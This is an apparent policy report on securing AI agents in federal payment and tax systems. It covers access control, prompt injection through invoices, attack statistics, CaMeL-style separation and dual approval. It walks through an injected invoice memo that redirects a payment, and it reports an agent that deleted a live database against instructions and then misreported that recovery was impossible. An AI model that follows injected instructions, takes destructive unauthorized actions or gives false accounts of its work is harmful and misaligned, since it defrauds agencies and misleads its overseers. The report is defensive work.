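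The database can also limit which rows and columns the agent sees. If the agent is working on one taxpayer's case, the database can add a condition to every query that restricts the results to that taxpayer's records. It can hide bank account numbers or show only the last four digits. The database has to enforce these limits itself, since an agent might ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

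A cap on the number of records is useful against the broad searches that Littlejohn used at the IRS, but an hourly cap is not enough for a program that runs continuously. At 200 records an hour, an agent could read 4,800 a day and about 1.75 million a year. A cap for each task is a stricter control, since an agent summarizing one case does not need to open a hundred others.

An agent that drafts payments should have an account that can create drafts but not certify them. The agency can narrow the agent's permissions further by having it submit a supplier's identification number and letting the payment software look up the bank account. The agent could still choose the wrong supplier or amount, but it could not send money to an account that isn't already on file.

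**Changing records.** An agency should not give an agent any permanent permission to change records. For example, when an agency needs to correct the accounting after PAM posts a payment to a default account, a token could let the agent change the accounting code on that payment once, within ten minutes. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can specify these limits, which are too detailed for ordinary scopes such as "create drafts". The system should keep the old code so that an employee can undo the change.

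Someone or something still has to approve each of these temporary permissions. If the server grants every request automatically, the agent has permanent access in practice. An employee who has to approve every request may soon start clicking "allow" without reading. For routine corrections, a fixed rule could decide most requests by granting access only when the payment is in the default account.

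Under Treasury's current rules, an agent should have no permission to release money. An agency can enforce this by never granting that permission to an agent's account, which is more reliable than denying requests one at a time.

Unneeded write access led to one of the best-known accidents with an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

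The details come mainly from Lemkin and Masad, not from an outside investigation, and the application had nothing to do with government. But the basic fault is clear enough: Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but its account could still delete the data. A coding agent can do nearly all its work on a test copy, and if this one had had access only to the copy, it could not have deleted the live records. A year later, NIST warned that agents with broad access may take unexpected routes to a goal and delete entire datasets along the way.

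Under least privilege, an agent will sometimes stop halfway through a legitimate task because it lacks a permission, and staff will be tempted to give it broad access so that it stops failing. But payment work is more predictable than coding, so an agency can run the agent on test records for a few weeks, see which permissions it uses, and grant only those that the responsible employee can justify.

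### Checking that access granted matches access approved

A carefully chosen set of permissions is of little use if an administrator grants something else, as happened with the mistaken write access at Treasury. The check itself is simple. If $A$ is the set of permissions an official approved and $G$ is the set the account actually has, the excess is:

$$E = G \setminus A$$

The agency should activate the account only if $E$ is empty. For example, suppose an official approves an agent to read invoices and create drafts, but an administrator adds the agent's account to a staff group that can also edit supplier records. That permission is in $G$ but not in $A$, so the check fails.

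The difficult part is finding $G$. A list of the permissions assigned directly to the account would miss the one it got from the group, so the software has to work out everything the account can do, including through other systems and other agents. This is harder for old payment systems that store permissions in their own formats.

Software can enforce the check that an agent's permissions match those an official approved. The approving official picks permissions from a fixed list, and the system saves the choice as a signed record. A program then creates the account from that record, so no administrator has to retype it. A second program reads the permissions back from the payment system and compares them with the record. The authorization server withholds the agent's credentials until the two match. The comparison should run again every night, because someone can change an account after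 activation. The administrators who grant permissions should not be able to edit the comparison program.

The check can't fix a bad approval or an unclear request like the one at Treasury, but a fixed list would reduce the confusion. The system could also cancel the approval whenever someone edits the request, so the official has to approve the final version.

### How permissions build up

Permissions that are correct at first become excessive over time. An agent set up to read invoices may get access to contracts for a special project, then to supplier records for a cleanup, and nobody has a reason to remove either permission. The agent's owner may move to another office, and a colleague may copy the agent for a new job. The copy then starts with every permission the original had.

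Periodic review is the standard remedy for unneeded permissions, and an enhancement to AC-6 in the moderate and high baselines requires it. Someone lists each account's permissions, the responsible employee confirms which ones the work still needs, and an administrator removes the rest. Reviewers with long lists tend to approve everything. Showing them when the agent last used each permission helps, although a permission used only at the end of the fiscal year would look idle for months. A better default is for every permission to expire on a set date unless the responsible employee renews it, because forgotten permissions then lapse.

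Agencies also close accounts that nobody has used for some time. This rule works poorly for agents, because an abandoned agent that runs on a schedule may sign in every night and never look inactive. Agencies should instead check whether anyone still uses the agent's results.

*The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), shows how these controls fail in practice. The audit concerns human users, so its lessons for agents are inferences. TIGTA is separate from the inspector general who audited the payment systems. It examined the Enterprise Data Platform, a cloud system that the IRS launched in 2022 to bring its data together. The platform holds records on more than 360 million individual taxpayers and 160 million business taxpayers, and it cost about $178.4 million from fiscal 2023 through 2025. By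 December 2025 it contained 46 datasets, nine of which were missing from the IRS's planning document, even though the IRS had revised it six times in three years.

The platform had 14 approved privileged accounts, whose users can change system settings and install software. IRS policy requires a central system to manage and record such accounts, but the system managed none of the 14. The platform runs on Treasury's cloud, and the IRS's central system can't manage accounts outside the IRS network. The IRS had known about this since January 2024. It said a Treasury security center was monitoring the accounts, but it could not show the auditors evidence of this.

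TIGTA also found that a privileged account had signed in without approved access because of an administrative error in the manual approval process. This is the same mismatch between approved and granted access, in a different part of Treasury and with more powerful permissions. In October 2025 the IRS added a dashboard to monitor privileged activity, but this detective control would not stop the same error from happening again.

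Other users kept their access after the IRS had removed their entitlements, the permissions required to use the platform. TIGTA withheld the number of users from the public report. Some of them signed in, and they could reach 38 datasets, including the one with individual taxpayer records. The request system should have notified the platform team to remove them, but staff had set up its notifications incorrectly. The team found these users in its own periodic account review and removed them immediately.

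The auditors found no "unauthorized access" to taxpayer records, but the report defines that term as willful access. The finding suggests that nobody was snooping, though the users still had access without approval. An agent with the same unapproved access would probably not count as willful either, whatever records it read.

Four more accounts had been idle for at least 90 days, when IRS rules require the agency to disable them. The platform team had to rely on Treasury, which disables idle accounts once a month and takes another two weeks to remove them, so an account could stay open for about six weeks past the limit. The IRS had planned to automate its account reviews by the third quarter of fiscal 2025, but the two networks could not communicate securely, and it expected to need nine more months. Until then, staff were reviewing accounts by hand every month.

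The IRS agreed with all four of TIGTA's recommendations. The central system also can't manage service accounts outside the IRS network, which is the most worrying detail for an agency planning to use agents. An agent on Treasury's cloud could well need such an account, which would then be outside the central system's control, like those of the 14 privileged users.

### Limits on copying data out

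Agencies use data loss prevention software to control where data goes after it leaves a database, since database permissions don't cover that. The software scans outgoing email, web uploads and files being copied to USB devices for patterns, such as nine digits in the format of a Social Security number, or for exact matches with values from a protected database. It can then block the transfer, hold it for review or only record it.

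The software can't read the contents of encrypted files, and it may miss a spreadsheet of names and payment amounts that matches none of its patterns. It also checks only the channels it covers and applies only the rules staff have set, which is how payment data left Treasury for another agency by email. Strict rules cause false alarms because many invoice and account numbers also have nine digits, and staff who get hundreds of these alarms will stop reading them.

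Agents widen these gaps because they rewrite what they read. Even if no one has bad intent, an agent could turn a payment record into a sentence such as "the clinic's director received forty-eight thousand dollars in March", which contains private information but no suspicious number. It could also disclose a taxpayer's name to a search company by including it in a web search.

Restricting where an agent can send data is therefore safer than trying to detect the data as it leaves. An agent that reads payment records could have no email or web access. If it has to write to suppliers, the email tool could accept only the address already on the case record. These limits make the agent less useful, but the agency could give web access to a second agent that has no access to private data.

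If a supplier runs the model, every record the agent reads goes to the supplier's servers. Blocking that transfer would stop the agent, so the agency has to decide beforehand which servers may receive the records and how long the supplier may keep them. The agency can also replace Social Security and bank account numbers with stand-in codes before the model receives a record, and have the payment software restore the real numbers afterward. The agent can usually match an invoice to an order without knowing either number.

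NIST's catalog includes an enhancement that requires an agency to prevent improper data transfers and to test its defenses by trying to get data out. None of the baselines include this enhancement, so an agency has to add it. To test an agent, staff could plant a fictitious taxpayer in the records and ask the agent to send out that person's details as an attachment, in a summary and through a web search. They should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool, since the tool may let it send data out in a new way.

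## Instructions hidden in the records an agent reads

Prompt injection lets an outsider use an agent's permissions without stealing its credentials. The attacker puts text in something the agent will read, such as an invoice or a letter, and words it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

Suppose an agency has an agent that reads invoices and updates the supplier file. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier sends an invoice. The order number and amount look right, but in the memo field the fraudster writes that the supplier has changed banks and asks the agency to replace the account number on file before paying. The agent makes the change, and the payment goes to the fraudster.

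A correct login, correct permissions and a complete log would not stop the agent from following an instruction hidden in the invoice. The agent signed in with its own credential, and the system accepted the change because the agent's account had permission to edit bank details. The log accurately shows that the agent changed the account number while working for Ortiz, the invoice clerk, but the entry looks like any other update. None of these controls shows whether the instruction came from the agency or from the invoice. Least privilege would help, since an agent that can't edit bank details can't carry out this instruction. The agency should in any case have kept editing bank details separate from preparing payments.

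Human clerks also fall for false notices of a new bank account, but they can tell a supervisor's instruction from a sentence in an invoice. An agent usually receives both in one combined input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces agent hijacking to this lack of separation.

Criminals have started hiding instructions for AI agents in emails and websites. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fraudulent invoices for around $88,000 that the company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. Most went to financial controllers. The emails looked like ordinary fake invoices to a person but also contained hidden instructions for any AI agent that read them. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another security company, found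 phishing emails aimed at both people and AI assistants. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) is the security firm Blue41's own account of testing the AI assistant at Bunq, a European bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message. The assistant didn't need permission to move money, because the attack was aimed at the customer.

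### How often attacks succeed

Developers train their models to ignore instructions in documents. Tests of how well this works give very different results, depending mostly on the model and how hard the attackers try.

In January 2025, CAISI published results from the US government's best-known test, which used an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks that the testers had held back. In a separate trial of five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 percent on one attempt to 80 percent after 25 attempts. These percentages are too old to judge a current model by, but later tests also show that tailored and repeated attacks succeed much more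 often.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The contestants had advantages that a fraudster would often lack, such as seeing the agent's whole conversation beforehand.

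Even 0.5 percent can be too high for a payment office, because a fraudster can send more than one invoice. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.005$ and 200 hostile invoices, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. Real attempts would not be fully independent. Sending 200 unusual invoices might also attract attention, but the fraudster could spread them across many agencies that use the same model.

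The competition also casts doubt on using a second agent as a safeguard. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time when the organizers replayed them on the other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks on weaker models rarely transferred to stronger ones. If a drafting agent and a checking agent both read invoice 17, the same memo may fool both.

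The newest test of current models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used a group of AI agents to attack each model in 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 tries per task. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in 66 of the tasks. Three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each did so in only one. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers to keep records away from a supplier could therefore be exchanging a privacy risk for a much higher risk of injection.

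These numbers probably overstate the danger for some kinds of attack. The attackers only had to make the agent take an unrelated, usually harmless action, and a model that does so might still refuse an obviously criminal instruction. The tests also ran without Google's extra defenses outside the model. But updating a supplier's bank account is routine office work, so a model may have little reason to find the request in invoice 17 suspicious.

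Some tests have found almost no successful attacks. Anthropic reported none against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for the previous model. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found no successes in 140 multi-step browser tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

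However, a result of zero may only mean that the attack was weak. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier automated methods never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. The paper's own method succeeded within ten tries in 93.8 percent of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0 percent against GPT-5.6-Terra. It also worked in 47.3 percent of cases against GPT-6-Luna, a model it had not trained on. Kurakin and colleagues saw a smaller version of the same effect. Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker attackers in every task over 150 tries, but resisted an equally capable attacker only 87 percent of the time.

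Buying a newer model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, 19.6 percent of attacks succeeded on average. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5.4, but also much worse than the small GPT-5-Nano. Because the differences are large, an agency should compare models on this risk specifically, and should assume that some attack will eventually fool whichever one it chooses.

Spending limits therefore belong in the payment software, where the agent's account can't change them. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

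### Separating reading from acting

A more dependable defense is to split the agent into one part that only reads untrusted text and another that acts without seeing it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to limit what injected text can do. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The designs are meant to guarantee this even if the model is easy to fool.

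| Pattern | How it could handle invoices | What injected text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions, such as "show the status of invoice 17", and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the invoice |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent commits to "read invoice, create draft" before it opens the invoice | Change the contents of the draft |
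| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice; the system then combines the answers | Get its own file wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | A planning model with tools asks a reading model without tools for particular values, and handles them without seeing them | Supply a false value |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which may call reading models | Supply a false value to the program |
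| Context minimization | A supplier's question becomes a database query, and the system deletes the question before the agent writes its reply | Influence the query, but not the wording of the reply |

The action-selector is the safest of these patterns, but only because it doesn't read the invoices. Plan-then-execute would block the change requested in invoice 17's memo, since changing a bank account was not in the plan. But if the plan includes a draft payment and the agent fills it in after reading the invoice, the memo could still supply the fraudster's account number. The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, lets the agency restrict each value separately.

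Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) combines the dual LLM pattern with a program and with rules about where data may go. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose Ortiz asks for a draft payment of invoice 17 against purchase order 302.

1. The planning model sees Ortiz's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

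```
order   = get_order(302)
account = get_bank_account(order.supplier)
invoice = read_invoice(17)
amount  = ask_reader(invoice, "total due", number)
create_draft(order, account, amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. Only the interpreter can call the tools.
3. At the fourth line, the interpreter gives the invoice to the reading model. This model has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only a number from it.
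4. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, recording where the value came from and who may see it. The account number comes from the supplier file, and the amount comes from an outside document.
5. Before creating the draft, the interpreter checks the tags against the agency's rules and either allows or refuses the action.

The memo may well fool the model that reads it, but that model can't edit the supplier file, and no line of the program does so. If the model returns a sentence about a new bank, the interpreter rejects it because the answer must be a number.

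The tags matter when a plan takes more than an amount from the document. Suppose a planning model mistakenly wrote a program that took the bank account from the invoice. The account number would carry an untrusted tag, and a rule could block any draft with such an account. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a recipient's address from an untrusted email keeps its label until the system checks it. However, the agency has to write a suitable rule for each tool, and a tool without one could still accept an untrusted account number.

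Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter rule for sending money, which forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source:

$$\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient untrusted} \lor \text{amount untrusted})$$

A ban on untrusted amounts would be too strict for ordinary invoices, because the amount nearly always comes from the supplier. A practical rule would still ban untrusted recipients, but accept an untrusted amount only if it matches the order and the delivery record. The CaMeLoT system also checks a whole plan before any of it runs. An agency could use this to reject a plan that leaves out a required approval, instead of finding out at the last step.

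A simpler design takes tools away from the agent when it starts reading untrusted text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof-checking program to study when this prevents leaks of private data. The system must withdraw the tools no later than the first untrusted read and never give them back. If it withdraws them later, even before the agent opens the secret file it needs for the task, injected text can make the agent send out private data already in its memory. The proofs cover leaks but not harmful actions such as changing a bank account, and they assume that each injected instruction triggers a single action.

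### What separation cannot stop

Injected text can still put a false amount in a valid field. If invoice 17 is for $4,800 and the injected text causes the reading model to return 48000, the interpreter receives a valid number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separation fixes which actions run and in what order, but false data can still reach those actions. It can also affect a choice that the planner has written into the program. If the plan sends an invoice for review only when the reading model answers "yes" to a question about unusual charges, an attacker can avoid the review by getting the model to answer "no".

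A dishonest supplier could also achieve the first result without prompt injection, by printing $48,000 on the invoice. Matching the amount against the order and the delivery record would catch the fraud in either case. With that check in place, prompt injection gives the fraudster little that an ordinary false invoice would not, which is a good standard for the whole design.

Separation also works poorly when the output has to be free text. Unlike a date field, a summary of a taxpayer's letter can contain almost anything, including an instruction to the employee who reads it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output to the user. They suggest scanning it for suspicious wording, but another model would do much of that scanning and could also make mistakes.

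CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. If Ortiz copies a paragraph from a supplier's email into the request, the planning model will treat it as part of the instruction. Payment staff should therefore identify documents by number instead of pasting in their contents. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if the agent contacts an outside website once for every pending payment, the website's owner can count the visits to learn how many payments are pending.

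The method makes an agent less useful, and using two models makes it slower and more expensive. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on a standard set of tasks at 67 percent under its strict rules. The method doesn't suit work whose steps nobody can plan before reading the document. For example, a letter disputing three different payments might need three different investigations. Routine invoices are a much better fit, since the steps are nearly always the same and the agency can send the exceptions to an employee.

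### A rule of thumb for records and payments

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for agencies that haven't yet designed such a system. It lists three abilities an agent may have: reading untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, such as a person's approval.

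An agent that reads records usually needs to handle both untrusted text and private data. The agent that the IRS plans to use for identity theft cases, for example, would read private tax data and replies from taxpayers, some of which may come from the thieves. Under Meta's rule, it should not be able to access the web, send email or change tax records. It could still give a draft summary to the employee handling the case.

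This would prevent a thief from using the agent to steal data, but not from influencing the summary. Meta's rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta considers less consequential, but such misinformation could lead the IRS to pay a refund to a thief. Instead of writing a summary, the agent could answer fixed questions, such as whether the taxpayer enclosed an identity document, and show the employee the page behind each answer.

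A payments agent tends to have all three properties, since it reads invoices, uses the supplier file and creates drafts. The supplier file is a sensitive system, even if it holds little private data, because it determines where money goes. The best solution is to divide the agent as CaMeL does, so that the part that creates drafts receives only an amount and a date from the invoice. An employee should confirm any change of bank details with the supplier.

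If the agency can't divide the agent, a person has to approve what it does, and the approval should specify the exact action. Dongol compares two versions of an email agent. When the user's approval allowed the agent to send one message of any kind, injected text could make it send private data before the intended message. When the approval covered the exact message, the agent could send nothing else. An approval for a payment should therefore cover one payee, one account number and one amount.

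Meta's rule applies to a single session, so it may not cover notes that an agent carries into a later session. An agent might copy part of invoice 17 into its notes on Monday, when it has no power to act, and read them on Tuesday while preparing payments. The agency should either delete the notes between sessions or treat them as untrusted, like the invoice.

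## Two-person approval of payments

Under two-person approval, a payment takes effect only when two authorized people agree to it. Banks call this maker-checker. One person prepares the payment, and the software holds it. Another person compares it with the invoice, the order and the delivery record, then approves it or sends it back. The software releases the payment only after confirming that two different people have acted and that each had the authority to do so. In Treasury's SPS, the data entry operator prepares the payment and the certifying officer approves it.

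Two-person approval also depends on who can appoint approvers. Under the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's rules, officials who designate certifying officers can't designate themselves unless they head the agency. The bureau is supposed to verify each designation form, but the Treasury Office of Inspector General found that bureau staff had accepted incomplete ones.

NIST's *SP 800-53* covers two-person approval in control enhancement AC-3(2), "dual authorization". The control text, which myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization* reproduces, requires an agency to enforce dual authorization for commands or actions that the agency lists. None of the baselines includes AC-3(2), so an agency has to add it. For a system that uses agents, the list should include payments as well as changes to payees' bank details, to an agent's permissions and to any limit on what an agent may pay.

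NIST suggests rotating approvers, because two employees who always work together could collude. It also tells agencies to weigh the risk of delay when public safety requires an immediate response. Invoices would seldom require one, but some disaster payments might.

AC-3(2) requires the approval of two authorized individuals. If an agent takes over the preparer's job and one certifying officer approves its drafts, only one person has looked at the payment. The screen may still show two names, and managers may believe they still have two-person approval. To preserve two-person approval, an employee has to examine the agent's draft before submitting it to the certifying officer.

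### Tying an approval to one payment

Suppose a certifying officer named Novak approves a payment of $4,800 for invoice 17. Before the payment leaves the agency's software, an agent changes the supplier's bank account number. If the software recorded Novak's approval only as a check mark beside the payment, the money goes to the new account and the record shows that Novak approved it.

A digital signature prevents this. The software first puts the details of the payment through a hash function, which turns them into a short fingerprint:

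$$h = H(\text{schedule number},\ \text{payee},\ \text{account},\ \text{amount},\ \text{expiry time})$$

Novak's credential then signs $h$ with a private key that only Novak controls. Before paying, the payment system recalculates the fingerprint from the details it is about to use and checks the signature against it. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different fingerprint, so the check fails and the payment stops. The preparer should sign the same fingerprint, which proves that both people agreed to the same payment.

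GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) recommends this kind of link. An electronic signature should be unique to the signer, under the signer's sole control and possible to verify, and any change to the data should invalidate it. GAO adds that passwords generally can't reveal whether someone has altered the data. The Defense Department has a similar legal rule. Under DoD's *Certifying Officers, Departmental Accountable Officials, and Review Officials* (2022), altering a certified voucher, the document that authorizes a payment, voids its certification. The official who pays the money must return an improper voucher for correction and a new certification. (DoD issued a newer edition of this chapter in October 2024.)

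Someone can use a signed approval twice. The inspector general found six duplicate payment schedules, worth nearly $300,000, in Treasury's international system. An official at an agency with its own disbursing authority had submitted the payments twice under the same schedule numbers, and the system had no check for repeats. The agency got the money back 38 days after the payments went out. A payment system should therefore accept each schedule number only once and reject expired approvals.

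The signature on a bulk file has to cover every line. When SPS is unavailable, an officer may, with permission, certify a bulk file by emailing a signed PDF with a one-time password. The bureau rejects the certification if the number of payments or the total doesn't match the file. Those checks would miss a changed bank account number, which alters neither figure, but a cryptographic hash of the whole file would detect it.

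The officer must also see the details that the signature covers. If an agent writes the summary on the approval screen, Novak could read "$4,800 to the usual account" but sign a different payment. The payment software should display the payee, account and amount directly from the data it is about to fingerprint.

### What a certifying officer answers for

Section 3325 of the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* title lets a federal disbursing official pay out money only on a voucher certified by the agency head or by "an officer or employee" whom the agency head has authorized in writing.

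Section 3528 of the U.S. Code, *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, makes the certifying officer responsible for the facts in the voucher and its supporting records, the arithmetic, and the legality of the payment. The officer must repay the government if a payment is wrong because the certificate was inaccurate or misleading, if the law prohibited the payment, or if the government didn't legally owe it.

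This liability is personal and automatic, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Relief from Liability*, a training sheet for certifying officers. The officer can ask for relief on either of two grounds. The first is that the officer relied on official records, didn't know the correct information and couldn't have discovered it "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". The second is that the government took on the obligation in good faith, it received value for the money, and no law specifically prohibited the payment.

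The statute gives the Comptroller General power to grant relief, but the Justice Department concluded in 1991 that this violated the separation of powers. Officers now apply to their own agencies. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) still described relief as the Comptroller General's decision. This dispute over GAO's authority is much older than the recent one over Circular A-123. An officer who doubts a payment's legality should ask the agency's general counsel beforehand. The Justice Department has said it would not sue an officer who obtained and followed counsel's opinion.

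Certifying payments in bulk doesn't reduce the liability. Since 1937, the law has allowed a certified list of people who receive regular payments to serve as a voucher. Under the DoD rules, whoever certifies a file is liable for every voucher in it that nobody certified individually, so one signature can make an officer liable for thousands of payments. Few officers could repay a large loss, so the liability is presumably useful mainly because it gives them a reason to look carefully and to refuse when they aren't sure.

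### Whether an agent could certify

Treasury's rules already bar an AI agent from certifying payments, and so does a statute, section 3325, which limits certification to the agency head and authorized officers or employees. An agent also has no money to repay a loss, so section 3528 would have no effect on it.

An agency might try to get around this by letting an agent use an officer's credential. Treasury's payment systems require a credential on a physical device, but software on the officer's computer might be able to use the device while the officer is signed in. The officer would then lose sole control of the signature, which GAO recommends they keep, and the certificate would imply an examination that never took place. The device should require a physical action, such as pressing a button, for each certification.

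Suppose an agent misreads invoice 17 and drafts a payment of $48,000 instead of $4,800, and Novak certifies it. Novak is liable for the extra $43,200, although the agency must try to recover it from the supplier. Novak's chance of relief would depend on what a diligent officer could have discovered. If Novak could have opened the invoice with one click and it clearly showed $4,800, the case for relief is weak. The case would be stronger if the agent had also changed the figure in the agency's records. Section 3528 doesn't define "official records", and it's uncertain whether an agent's summary would count, so officers would be unwise to assume that it does.

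The Defense Department can share this responsibility by appointing "departmental accountable officials", who supply the information that certifying officers rely on. They can be personally liable if they supply it negligently and an improper payment results. Nobody may be both an accountable official and a certifying officer for the same type of payment. The employee responsible for an agent that drafts payments would be a good choice for accountable official. Civilian agencies could name such an employee too, but the statute that creates the liability covers only the Defense Department.

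### How far an officer may rely on software and samples

GAO has accepted for decades that certifying officers can't examine everything. Its 2000 guide says the volume of payments makes it "virtually impossible" for them to review every invoice, so they have to rely on systems, controls and other staff. The guide calls for documented assurance that the controls work and keep working, including separated responsibilities, written procedures, and reviews frequent and deep enough to show that the system is reliable. In 2003 GAO added that automation leaves the officer's legal liability "unaltered".

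An agent may behave differently after its supplier updates the model, so the assurance for an agent should specify the model version and expire when that version changes.

The U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies*, section 3521, also lets agencies examine a statistical sample of vouchers before payment if this saves money. An officer who follows the procedure in good faith isn't liable for an error in a voucher that wasn't examined, if the officer and the agency diligently try to recover the money. The Comptroller General may limit the dollar amount of the vouchers that agencies sample. The limit was $2,500 in both GAO's 2000 guide and the Defense Department's 2022 rules, so inflation had considerably lowered its real value.

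GAO's test for whether sampling saves money is:

$$C_{\text{sample}} + L_{\text{missed}} < C_{\text{all}}$$

The left side is the cost of examining the sample plus the expected losses from errors in the other vouchers. The right side is the cost of examining every voucher.

In 2003 the Defense Finance and Accounting Service asked GAO to raise the limit to $500,000 for contract payments. Its Columbus office handled about 78,000 vouchers a month, worth $7.2 billion. Software checked and paid about 35,000 of them automatically, and about 120 examiners and supervisors processed the rest by hand. A small independent team then reviewed about 1,500 vouchers a month. The office wanted that team to check every manually processed voucher of $500,000 or more and a statistical sample of the others. It estimated the reviews would cover 53 percent of the money instead of 6.5 percent, and save $4.2 million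 a year.

GAO refused to approve the plan. The office had not shown how it chose its earlier samples, so their error rate was not a reliable estimate for the other vouchers. It had also counted only the first error on each invoice. GAO thought the office had based the $500,000 threshold on the number of available staff, when it should have started from the level of error it could accept. Officers who relied on the plan would have risked personal liability.

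GAO's criticism of the statistics was sound, but the refusal left in place a review that covered much less of the money. An agency that uses AI agents will face the same choice on a larger scale. If it bases the number of drafts it reviews on how many reviewers it has, GAO's objection will apply again.

### Why second approvers miss errors

A second review can catch many errors that the first one missed. The independent team in Columbus found at least one error in 2,019 of 15,021 vouchers (13.4 percent) that examiners had already processed by hand. Some of these errors led to overpayments totaling about $4.8 million over ten months. Reviewers had picked the vouchers by judgment rather than at random, so the error rate for all vouchers may have been lower.

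Adding approvers doesn't help if they all misunderstand the same thing. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them almost $900 million of its own money. The trial court's opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), explains how the payment got past three people.

For technical reasons, Citibank's staff had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and direct the principal to an internal account to keep it from leaving the bank. The software required them to enter that account in three fields. The contractor who prepared the payment filled in only one. A second contractor checked the entry, and a senior manager at the bank gave final approval. All three believed that one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't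 give the amount, and some money was supposed to leave.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Several lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the trial court allowed them to keep it. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2022.

People approving an AI agent's work could make the same mistake as Citibank's approvers, although no agent was involved in that case. They may know the rules for paying an invoice and still not understand how the software will process the agent's entry. Citibank's approvers needed to see the result of the entry, such as "$900 million will leave the bank today", next to the amount they expected. A fixed limit would have been better still, because stopping a payment more than a hundred times the interest due should not depend on someone noticing it.

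Researchers have also tested how well people catch errors when they believe the work comes from an AI system, though none of the following experiments involved payments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested grade that the radiologists thought an AI system had produced, but some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent.

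Training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those given correct advice scored 84.9 percent on average, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent.

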